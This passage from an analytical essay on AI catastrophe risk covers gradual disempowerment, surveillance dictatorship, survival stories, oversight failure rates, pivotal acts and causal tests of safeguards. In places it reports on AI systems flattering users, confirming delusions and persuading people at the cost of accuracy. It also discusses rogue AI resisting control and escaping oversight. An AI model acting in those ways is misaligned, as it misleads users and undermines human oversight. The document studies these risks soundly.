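|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race and AI-assisted spying increase tension between nuclear powers |
| Pandemics | False claims spread by recommendation software reduce vaccination and mask-wearing, and AI tools help people to design pathogens |
| Climate change | Online misinformation prevents agreement on what to do, and training AI uses energy |
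| Unaligned AGI | Companies or states in a race neglect safety, and keep doing so until somebody builds AGI |
| Permanent dictatorship | AI surveillance gives governments more power over citizens |

Polarisation and arms races also affect every source of risk. Polarised legislatures find it harder to pass laws against any danger, and an arms race takes money and attention from all other dangers. To show how little attention some dangers receive, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Its annual budget was $1.4 million, less than the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant.

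They tentatively conclude that tension between states matters most, because it affects five of the six sources they consider, while power over citizens affects only one. They admit that this way of counting is crude. It treats strong and negligible influences as equal, and some of these influences are negligible. For example, they cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Humanity emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so even a model that emitted a thousand times as much would add less than 0.001% to the total.

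The pandemic route is more convincing, because misinformation impeded vaccination during Covid-19. Still, misinformation is much older than AI. To estimate how much AI added, researchers would have to compare actual vaccination rates with what they would have been if people had got their news without recommendation software.

### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions break down in MISTER, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about institutions that keep running but no longer serve people. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states have mostly served people until now. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems have needed human participation to function. A government that let its population starve would lose its taxpayers and soldiers, whether or not it held elections. AI that replaces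 human participants directly reduces this need, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit control then weakens too.

In the economy, this is the loss of trade leverage that Critch describes in the production web. Culture also depends on people. Songs, jokes, religions and political ideas have spread only if people wanted to repeat them, and a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out. AI can now write this material and choose who sees it, and increasingly AI reads it too. If agents wrote most articles and other agents summarised them, a style or an idea could spread because it suited the agents. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-generated culture will exploit human weaknesses, for instance by offering companionship that is always easier than friendship.

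The state could become an efficient bureaucracy in which people have no real part. Citizens might still vote, but software would draft the laws, assess the taxes and decide the appeals, and ministers would need other software to explain the results. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that democracy spread largely through competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies. If machines did the producing and the fighting, governments would lose that reason to keep citizens educated and content.

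Oil-rich states offer a test of this argument. Rulers who live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers, and political scientists have found that oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, though they dispute why. Norway, an encouraging exception, had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. A state can evidently keep serving people after it stops needing their taxes, at least if it had strong institutions beforehand. But the test is only partial, because Norway still needed Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials.

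A society can normally use one of the three systems to correct another. Voters can tax an industry that impoverishes them, newspapers can expose a corrupt government, and customers can boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in one system weaken these corrections. If automation shrinks wages, unions and local newspapers have fewer paying members and readers, while companies that own AI have more money for lobbying and advertising. Parliament becomes less likely to tax those companies, and voters hear fewer arguments for doing so. Wages then fall further, and people are less able to object.

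The process doesn't require any AI to disobey. Wilbin, who interviewed Duvenaud in August 2025, summarises the argument as one in which people lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it’s told". Christiano's reply to the production web, that well-aligned AI would warn its owners, also applies here. It has the same limit, because warning owners would do little for people who own nothing.

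"Gradual" describes the speed of the process, not the ability of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will compete successfully with people in almost all of society's functions, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. A single system that could do all this would be AGI, and Tomašev and colleagues also count a patchwork of systems that can do it together as AGI. The full theory therefore gives little support to never-AGI, and it supports before-AGI only if AGI has to be a single system. Its main contribution is to drop the assumption that AI must rebel to cause a catastrophe.

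Chin mixes the two theories under the name "gradual loss of control". Chin's definition includes Kasirzadeh's triggering event, but the flowchart shows an economy that displaces workers until they can't afford to live. These harms need different remedies, since spare transformers and backup generators would help against the blackout but not against permanent unemployment.

### Rulers who need fewer people

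A partial version of gradual disempowerment needs much less than AGI. Dictators have always depended on large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or at least one person in seventy. The people a dictator depends on can refuse, as soldiers in Petrograd did during the Russian revolution of February 1917, when they stopped firing on crowds and joined them. The tsar abdicated within days.

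AI can already do much of the work of surveillance, such as transcribing phone calls, recognising faces and picking out the few conversations worth an officer's time. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised, including advanced democracies. Private companies contribute as well. By 2021 Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police and fire departments. Kasirzadeh adds that governments in Greece and Poland used spyware against opposition politicians and activists.

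Punishment is harder to automate. Software can freeze a bank account, cancel a travel permit or issue a fine without any official's consent, but arresting somebody, guarding a prison or clearing a square still takes police officers and soldiers, who might refuse in large enough numbers to stop it. Armed drones and robots would reduce the number of people a ruler had to keep loyal, and a few hundred technicians are easier to pay and watch than an army of conscripts who have relatives among the protesters.

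Surveillance mainly protects a ruler against revolt. Tyrannies also commonly end when the ruler dies or loses a war, which surveillance does less to prevent. Surveillance with human enforcers therefore makes a long and brutal dictatorship more likely even without AGI, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship would need something more, such as machines that would obey any successor and could defeat any rival.

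### The objection that people fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the theories of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which makes harm worse, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow it. The societies they describe slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He regards this as a mild form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

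Jedlička's historical examples are of people who resisted industrialisation rather than merely adapting to it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The tensions of industrialisation produced socialist parties and, eventually, some of the twentieth century's great conflicts. Resistance to AI has also begun. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike, and some have tried to corrupt the data companies use to train AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than hand-loom weavers were.

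He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of job protection and welfare, may cushion workers better than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party may restrict any use of AI that threatens its hold on power. This is a problem for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe disempowerment that is global and permanent. People's feelings about AI could diverge too. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent machines that limit their freedom, and each group could form a political movement.

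Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". This would be an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve explosively, and it could happen before that point. Fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Predictions that people will lose control of AI could instead turn out false because people believed them and organised to stop AI.

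The objection is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, because her theory allows for correction. The line for accumulative risk in her diagram zigzags, and she explains that the dips stand for local recoveries. In a footnote, she asks how researchers could detect the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The objection applies more to MISTER, where nobody successfully repairs anything and the protests only add to the chaos.

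Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it. The example of the Luddites supports their view, since the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. But that government needed soldiers who would obey, and every government will still need them for some years. Resistance is most likely to succeed while workers, soldiers and officials are still necessary, so its success depends largely on whether people recognise the problem in time.

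Resistance also doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and fix a society's path permanently. He also accepts that some futures may end in the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. These concessions don't refute his claim that there are more possible futures than the two theories describe.

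### A toy model of the disagreement

A toy model makes the disagreement more precise. Its numbers are invented, and no real society has a single quantity of harm. Let H be the level of harm, g the rate at which harm grows by itself, and c the rate at which a healthy society corrects it. Harm weakens correction, so the actual rate of correction is c − kH, where k measures how much each unit of harm weakens it. Then

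yearly change in H = H × (g − (c − kH))

The two rates are equal when H = (c − g) ÷ k, which is 5 when g = 0.10, c = 0.15 and k = 0.01. Harm shrinks when H is below 5 because correction outpaces growth, but above 5 it grows and weakens correction further, which makes it grow faster. Correction stops when H reaches 15, and harm then grows at the full 10% a year.

| Harm at the start | Growth rate | Correction rate | Harm after 20 years |
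|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 11% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 10% | 9% | 9.1 |
| 8 | 10% | 7% | 35 |

Two societies that start with harm at 4 and at 6 look much alike in the first year, when harm falls by 1% in the first and rises by 1% in the second. After twenty years, the second has three times as much harm as the first. A shock can also push a society over the threshold. A society with harm at 3 recovers from a blackout that adds 1 but never recovers from one that adds 3.

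In the basic model, every harm below the threshold fades, so small harms can build up to it only if something keeps adding new ones. To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, suppose that new uses of AI each add 0.005 units of harm a year, whatever the existing level. Twelve such uses add 0.06, and harm settles at 2. Thirteen add 0.065, which is just above the most this society can absorb (0.0625), and harm grows without limit, slowly at first. None of the thirteen uses is worse than the others, so a regulator who assessed them one by one could approve them all.

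Jedlička objects that k has the wrong sign, at least at first. More harm makes people angrier, and anger leads to strikes, lawsuits and new laws. If each unit of harm strengthened correction, there would be no threshold, and harm would always fall back. A compromise is to assume that harm first provokes people and later disables them. Suppose correction is 0.15 + 0.02H − 0.002H². It rises from 15% a year to a peak of 20% when H is 5, then declines and still reaches zero when H is 15. Without the stream of new harms, the threshold moves from 5 to about 12. Resistance therefore more than doubles the harm society can survive, but a large enough shock could still start a runaway.

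Both sides could accept this version. They would then disagree about numbers, such as how much harm it takes before people lose the ability to resist and how close AI is likely to bring them to that point.

### What researchers would have to measure

Estimating g requires measuring one harm repeatedly under a fixed definition, such as yearly losses per thousand people to fraud that uses faked voices. Counts of news reports are unsuitable because they also change with journalists' interest. Comparing regions that adopted a technology at different times would help separate AI's effect from other trends.

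To estimate c, researchers could measure how quickly things return to normal after a setback, such as how long a court takes to reverse wrongful decisions by a benefits program. These measurements could also give early warning, because if a society recovers more and more slowly, it may be approaching its threshold even if the level of harm still looks modest. In the toy model, half the effect of a small extra shock disappears in about 23 years if new uses of AI add 0.04 units of harm a year, but in about 69 years if they add 0.06.

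The number k is both the most important and the hardest to estimate. If badly governed countries have more harm, bad government could be the cause, so researchers would need to find a harm that struck some places more or less by chance and check whether those places handled later, unrelated problems worse. For example, they might study whether towns hit by a deepfake scandal vaccinated fewer people in the next epidemic.

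*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes several indicators relevant to correction, including how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations, how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, and whether agencies can still coordinate policy without AI. Fewer challenges could mean either that officials had given up or that the recommendations had improved. Inserting deliberate errors and counting how many of them officials catch would show which.

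Sahoo also simulates the process in a world that already has AGI. In the simulation, human capacity to govern falls by 8% a year if people delegate every decision, plus another 9% a year if they leave their skills unused. Institutions pass a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with ordinary safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

These dates deserve little weight. In Sahoo's equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, so the model excludes training and reform, which is Jedlička's complaint. The rates come mainly from research on outsourcing and forgotten skills, not on governments that use AI. Some of that research reports losses of 10% a month or more, which would compound to over 70% a year, far above the 8% and 9% in the model.

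### Persuasion, lost skill and dependence on advice

Some recent studies measure individual steps in this process. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The models changed people's opinions, and the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, roughly 40% of the change in opinion remained.

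This is good evidence of a possible harm, but it doesn't show that the harm accumulates. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 4 remain after a month. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, a similar conversation every month would raise the total shift to at most about 17 points. If the last 4 points never fade, each month adds another 4 until the person's opinion can hardly move any further. A single follow-up measurement can't distinguish these cases. Neither case involves persuasion making people worse at correcting false beliefs, which would need a separate test.

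Research on doctors comes closer to measuring k. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If reliance on AI caused the fall, it weakened the skill doctors need to notice the AI's mistakes. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. It also compares just two periods, so we can't tell whether the doctors' skill kept declining, levelled off or would return with practice.

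In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study most directly about disempowerment, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusions of persecution or writes an emotional message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the proportion of conversations with these risks rose over time, and users rated them more highly than others.

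A rising proportion is evidence only about g, and it is uncertain evidence because Claude's users and the problems they bring to it may have changed. The high ratings more strongly suggest weak correction. A company that trained its models on users' approval could make the problem worse, and users would have no obvious reason to complain. To detect accumulation itself, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether those who relied most on a chatbot's judgement became less able to notice when it was wrong.

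## Working backwards from worlds where deployment goes acceptably

Researchers could need many years to find out whether harm from AI is accumulating, and governments have to choose safeguards before then. One way is to imagine a good future and work backwards. Suppose that by 2076 AI does much of the world's work and things have gone acceptably. Nobody has killed millions of people with an engineered virus, and automated companies haven't used up the farmland. Governments can then ask what people must have done for this to be true, and whether anyone is doing it now.

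In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for ways people could escape. In her commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains how this reverses the usual argument. Most writers on AI risk take humanity's survival for granted and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

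Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. Someone who calls every disaster story speculative is also predicting the future by expecting no disaster, and that prediction may be just as speculative. This is a fair point, but moving the burden of proof adds no evidence about how dangerous AI is. The starting assumption is also harder to defend for risks without AGI, since nobody has shown that a protein-design tool will destroy humanity unless somebody stops it.

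### What "acceptably" has to specify

For deployment to go acceptably, humanity must at least survive. Cappelen and colleagues, who consider a period of a few thousand years, say that humanity fails to survive if everybody dies, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

Cappelen and colleagues' definition of survival would include a world where AI systems governed but left people free in their private lives. Bostrom might call that world an existential catastrophe, and it is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. An outcome should therefore count as acceptable only if people in general, not just the owners of AI companies, can still influence how AI is used.

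People should also be able to correct mistakes. Two countries might be equally rich and peaceful in 2076, but if one could no longer replace the software that ran its courts, any error in that software would last.

Vredenburgh would also require a decent level of wellbeing, because AI could compete with people for resources until human lives became miserable. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would happen without leading to extinction. They argue that if an AI's goals led it to take enough resources to reduce people to subsistence, the same goals would probably lead it to push them below that level. They also find it hard to see how people could stay poor if humans controlled the AI. But a few owners could control it while everyone else had nothing left to sell, so Vredenburgh's requirement seems worth keeping.

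Finally, somebody has to decide whether a deployment that leads to recoverable disasters counts as acceptable. Humanity could survive a pandemic that killed fifty million people, but hardly anyone would call the deployment acceptable if AI had helped to cause it. Cappelen and colleagues allow readers to replace the destruction of humanity with the death of millions throughout their argument. Doing so would change the probabilities a great deal, because the evidence for catastrophe without AGI is much stronger for recoverable disasters than for existential ones.

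### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an argument that has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four main ways this could happen.

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. The first premise fails.
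- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to extremely powerful AI. The first premise fails here too.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. The second premise fails.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI has the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it. The second premise fails.

Supporters of a technical plateau argue that intelligence may consist of many abilities that don't add up to one quantity, that planning may require a new kind of AI, and that developers may run out of human data for training. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such problems matter more over decades than over thousands of years. AI that helps improve AI could also speed up progress. Extremely powerful AI doesn't have to be superintelligent, since millions of human-level systems controlling factories and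 weapons might be enough.

A ban would also have to last for thousands of years. Countries could enforce it with treaties like the one on chemical weapons, with a taboo like the one on human cloning, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. But people don't agree that AI threatens their existence, governments and companies want its benefits, and each competitor gains from continuing while everybody shares the risk.

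Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could help people agree on a ban. It would help most if it were large, AI had clearly caused it, and no simple fix would have prevented it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met only one of these conditions. AI agents clearly carried it out, but the harm was limited, and better isolation might well have prevented it.

Survival requires only a minimal form of alignment, in which powerful AI is indifferent to people, perhaps because it cares only about mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this indifference would last, because AI needs energy and other resources that people also want, and it may resist human attempts to control it. Companies also have little use for indifferent AI. If a system ignored people and left for space, its makers would try to build another that would work for them.

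Oversight is difficult because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an off switch or a person watching a screen, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of failure over 3,000 years would be about 26%. At 1 in 1,000 a year, it would be about 95%. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when AI's abilities advance faster than the safeguards. They also expect developers who have safe systems to keep building more powerful ones.

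Several of these obstacles depend heavily on the period being long. Over fifty years, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to only about 0.5%, so someone planning only as far as 2076 can be much more hopeful about both oversight and a ban.

### The arithmetic of survival

To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. They borrow the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. If f₁ to f₄ are the chances that each layer fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed, then

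probability of destruction = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

If each of the four layers has a 0.5 chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 0.9 chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and if each has a 0.1 chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues consider this last estimate unreasonably confident, and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Even if a plateau is 80% likely, the risk is below 5% only if alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time without one.

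The formula doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because each chance already takes the earlier failures into account, but such chances are hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we are equally likely to be in a world where countries race to build AI and each layer fails 90% of the time, or in a calmer world where each fails 10% of the time. Each layer then fails half the time overall, yet all four fail together about 33% of the time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly criticizes the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random when the structure of a system strongly affects where failures occur. The paper recommends designs that remove a hazard over designs that add controls.

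The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the list of stories may be incomplete. For example, humanity might survive because well-behaved AI systems restrain dangerous ones. Since adding a missing story would lower the estimated risk, he treats the estimate as an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. However, the estimate is an upper bound only if people are safe once AI reaches a plateau.

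### A plateau with a risk of its own

The calculation counts a plateau in AI progress as survival. But if AI stopped improving tomorrow, a genome model would still work, and two countries could still connect their warning systems to their missiles. Vredenburgh raises this objection with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks in mind. If the danger comes from many connected uses of AI that gradually weaken institutions, a limit on technical progress doesn't remove it.

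The calculation can allow for this by giving the plateau a risk of its own. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a technical plateau has a probability of 0.5 and carries a 4% risk of existential catastrophe. If there is no technical plateau, the other three layers each fail half the time, so all three fail with a probability of 0.125. Then

probability of destruction = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0825

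This is about 8%, compared with 6% before. If a ban left the same 4% risk, the total would be about 9%.

The table applies the 4% to both kinds of plateau, for five sets of estimates that Cappelen and colleagues give as examples.

| View | Chance of either plateau | Original risk | Risk with 4% added to plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 99% | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 75% | 6.3% | 9.3% |
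| Most hopeful about alignment | 28% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 34% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Pessimist | 19% | 65.6% | 66.4% |

The correction hardly changes the estimate of the pessimist, who expects powerful AI to arrive and probably destroy humanity, but it multiplies the strong optimist's estimate by about 400. So people who doubt that AI will ever become extremely powerful have the most reason to study catastrophe without AGI.

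Cappelen and colleagues can answer that their definition already covers the problem, because a technical plateau in their sense means that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or in a terrorist's hands. They add in their reply to Vredenburgh that if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, there would have been no technical plateau. This definition makes the calculation consistent, but it means that a halt in progress counts as a plateau only if AI is still at a harmless level. Someone who gives a plateau a 50% chance because training data may run out has estimated only the chance that progress stops. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before either had powerful AI, but they leave that case out of their classification.

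Nobody knows how large the plateau's own risk is. The evidence on biological and computer attacks suggests that 4% could be too high for existential catastrophe, but it could easily be too low for a disaster that kills millions over several centuries. Cappelen and colleagues write that humanity would need to do very little to avoid destruction under a technical plateau. But if the plateau has its own risk, people would still need to screen DNA orders and keep a false alarm from starting a war.

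### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Many governments could agree on a ban, or a single laboratory could impose one by building a powerful AI and using it to destroy everyone else's chips. The second would be a pivotal act, a single large action by one person, institution or AI system that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AGI, uses destroying the chips as his example. He argues that nothing much weaker would work, because preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AGI takes a great deal of power.

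In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agrees that humanity may need a large change of direction but doesn't want one actor to make it. A laboratory that planned to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into hurrying. Its chief executive might also reasonably distrust its own staff, because the plan would require people willing to violate property laws and national borders.

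Critch recommends a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies built different parts for their own territory. Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because the change can happen piece by piece, though he admits that coordinating it would be very hard.

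Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening than his only because it was vaguer. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and detected rogue AI in China or Russia, and whether a false alarm would make it fire. A third suspected that a rogue AI could hack any software complex enough to recognise it.

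These objections seriously weaken the case for the immune system, but they do less to weaken the distinction. Twenty governments acting together can be just as coercive as one laboratory, so the number of participants doesn't settle whether a plan is acceptable. Still, people can stop a gradual process halfway if the first steps go badly, which is no longer possible once a laboratory has destroyed the world's chips.

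The case for a single act is also weaker when the danger doesn't come from AGI. Yudkowsky wants to prevent the first dangerous AGI, and one decisive act might conceivably do that. But design models, DNA suppliers and automated companies are spread across many countries, and new ones keep appearing, so protection against them has to continue as long as they exist.

### Reversing Critch's test

Critch varied who automated first in the production web and found the same bad ending each time, which he takes as a sign of a robust agent-agnostic process. The test can also be run in reverse, by writing several versions of a good ending in which different people or institutions bring it about, and keeping only the conditions that all the versions share. Critch does not propose this reversal, which extends his idea.

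Cappelen and colleagues come close to this approach in their discussion of bans. They imagine leaders adopting a ban after careful reflection, after AI persuades them, or after an accident. They write that in every such story, decision-makers must be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, think that the risks outweigh the benefits, and be able to coordinate.

A good way to check such a list is to look for a scenario that lacks one condition and still ends well. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe one in which leaders ban AI because it could upset an order that favours them, whether or not they think it endangers anyone else. And if one country made all the advanced chips, it could prevent everyone's research without any agreement. This leaves two weaker conditions, that whoever controls the means of building powerful AI prefers to stop and that nobody else can continue.

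The reversed test has the same weakness as Critch's stories, because its user invents the versions and may fail to imagine one that breaks the pattern. It also can't rule out luck, since humanity might avoid an engineered pandemic only because nobody competent tried to cause one.

### A misuse pathway

For the misuse chain, a good outcome could be a century without an engineered pandemic that kills millions. In one version, governments require every DNA supplier to screen orders and every maker of desktop DNA machines to build in screening. In another, governments do little, but insurers refuse to cover suppliers that don't screen, and developers limit the riskiest models to researchers they have vetted. In a third, the models spread freely and screening often fails. Someone releases a virus, but health agencies detect it within days, and clean indoor air and stockpiled masks keep the outbreak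 small.

No single safeguard succeeds in all three versions. All they have in common is a very low expected number of disasters. For a 90% chance of a century without a disaster, that number can be no more than about 0.001 a year. In the invented example used for the misuse chain, AI raised it to 0.25 a year, so safeguards would have to reduce it about 240-fold. A single safeguard would have to stop 99.6% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while three independent ones would each have to stop about 84%.

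The versions also have several processes in common:

- somebody maintains strong obstacles to an attack, or to the spread of an outbreak, wherever an attacker could work;
- somebody keeps testing those obstacles against new threats and repairs the ones that fail, as screening companies did when Wittmann and colleagues showed that altered proteins could get past them;
- somebody pays for all this during decades in which nothing happens;
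- people who find a weakness can report it to those who can fix it without also informing attackers.

Clean indoor air comes closest to making the repeated testing unnecessary, but filters do little against viruses that spread by touch or through water, so someone would still have to monitor for those.

### An economic pathway

An acceptable alternative to the production web would be a world in 2076 where machines do most of the work but people remain prosperous and can still change their governments. In one version, production still needs work that many people can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In another, wages have almost disappeared, and governments tax automated companies to pay everyone an income. In a third, taxes are low, but nearly everyone owns shares in the companies through a pension fund.

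| Possible condition | People still work | Governments pay an income | People own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people live on wages | Yes | No | No |
| Automated companies pay high taxes | No | Yes | No |
| Most people have a source of income or bargaining power that others can't easily take away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody can inspect automated companies and stop them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
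| Companies that accept these limits don't lose out to companies that don't | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Critch's story lacks the last three conditions. In it, workers retire comfortably but cannot protect what they receive, regulators lose the records they need, and stricter countries lose influence to more permissive ones.

If wages are going to disappear, people would be much safer if they arranged the taxes or shares while employers and governments still depended on their work.

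Accidents are unlikely to provide a warning in time. Vredenburgh points out that a connected system can absorb shocks until it reaches a tipping point, so early failures don't lead to stricter rules. Before the last financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another bank, which made it easy to overlook how small banks' reserves had become. Central banks now use stress tests to assess how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants similar methods for measuring how vulnerable societies are to AI. A government could estimate what most households would live on if wages halved, or order an automated company to stop for a day to check whether it complies.

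Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to lead to a ban on further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that labour unrest has usually only delayed automation. They mention one lasting exception, New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol because of a law inspired by fears of automation. They add that unrest doesn't cross borders, so angry workers in the United States would have little influence on Chinese policy. A country that limited its own companies would therefore also need its trading partners to adopt similar limits, or a way to keep out goods from unrestricted companies.

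## Testing which safeguards made the difference

A condition shared by all the imagined good futures may not have helped cause them. Suppose independent auditors inspect automated companies in every scenario where people keep control of those companies. The auditors may have prevented a disaster, or perhaps only calm, well-governed countries hired auditors and would have been fine without them. In the second case, a government that copied the audits would gain nothing.

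Courts face a similar problem when they decide who caused an injury, and they usually start with the but-for test. Under this test, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light caused the injury because the cyclist would have been unhurt if the driver had stopped. If the driver's licence had also expired, renewing it wouldn't have prevented the crash, so the expired licence wasn't a cause.

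Nobody can see what would have happened without a safeguard, so people usually compare cases that had it with cases that didn't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that this can mislead, because observing a factor is different from setting it. A low barometer reading is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Pearl writes P(good | audits) for the chance of a good outcome in worlds that happen to have audits. Using what is called the do-operator, he writes P(good | do(audits)) for the chance if somebody introduced audits everywhere, regardless of what would otherwise have led people to adopt or reject them.

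### Audits in 1,000 invented worlds

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, half have weak competition between AI companies and half have strong competition. Audits exist in 80% of the worlds with weak competition and 20% of those with strong competition. Outcomes are good in 90% of the worlds with weak competition and 50% of those with strong competition, whether or not there are audits.

| Competition | Audits | Worlds | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
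|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Weak | No | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Strong | Yes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | No | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Audits are present in 410 of the 700 good worlds (59%) and 90 of the 300 bad worlds (30%), but they make no difference at either level of competition. Adding audits to the 500 worlds without them would therefore leave the number of good worlds at 700, while weakening competition wherever it is strong would raise the number to 900. Somebody who studied only the percentages would probably recommend audits.

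In Pearl's notation,

P(good | audits) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(good | do(audits)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The first calculation covers only worlds that already have audits, and four-fifths of those have weak competition. The second covers all the worlds, half of which have weak competition.

This conclusion assumes that competition affects whether companies accept audits, which the table doesn't show. Audits might instead weaken competition, because a company that has to wait for an inspection gains little by rushing. The table could then be the same, but good outcomes would occur in 82% of worlds with audits everywhere and 58% with none. Comparing only worlds with equal competition would hide this benefit, since audits help by weakening competition. Researchers would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as whether competition eased before or after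 the audits began. Assigning audits at random would also settle the question, if governments allowed it.

### When either of two safeguards would have been enough

Suppose a terrorist orders DNA for a dangerous virus. The supplier's software flags the sequence, and a clerk separately rejects the order because the customer's address is a block of flats. Either safeguard would have stopped the order without the other, so neither passes the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the supplier saved money by dropping every safeguard that failed the test, it would drop both, and the next terrorist would get the DNA.

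The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a remedy called the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The software's flag and a company rule against filling flagged orders were together enough to stop the sale. The rule alone would not have stopped it, so the flag was a cause. By the same reasoning, the clerk was also a cause. A safety poster on the office wall was not, because it isn't a necessary part of any such set.

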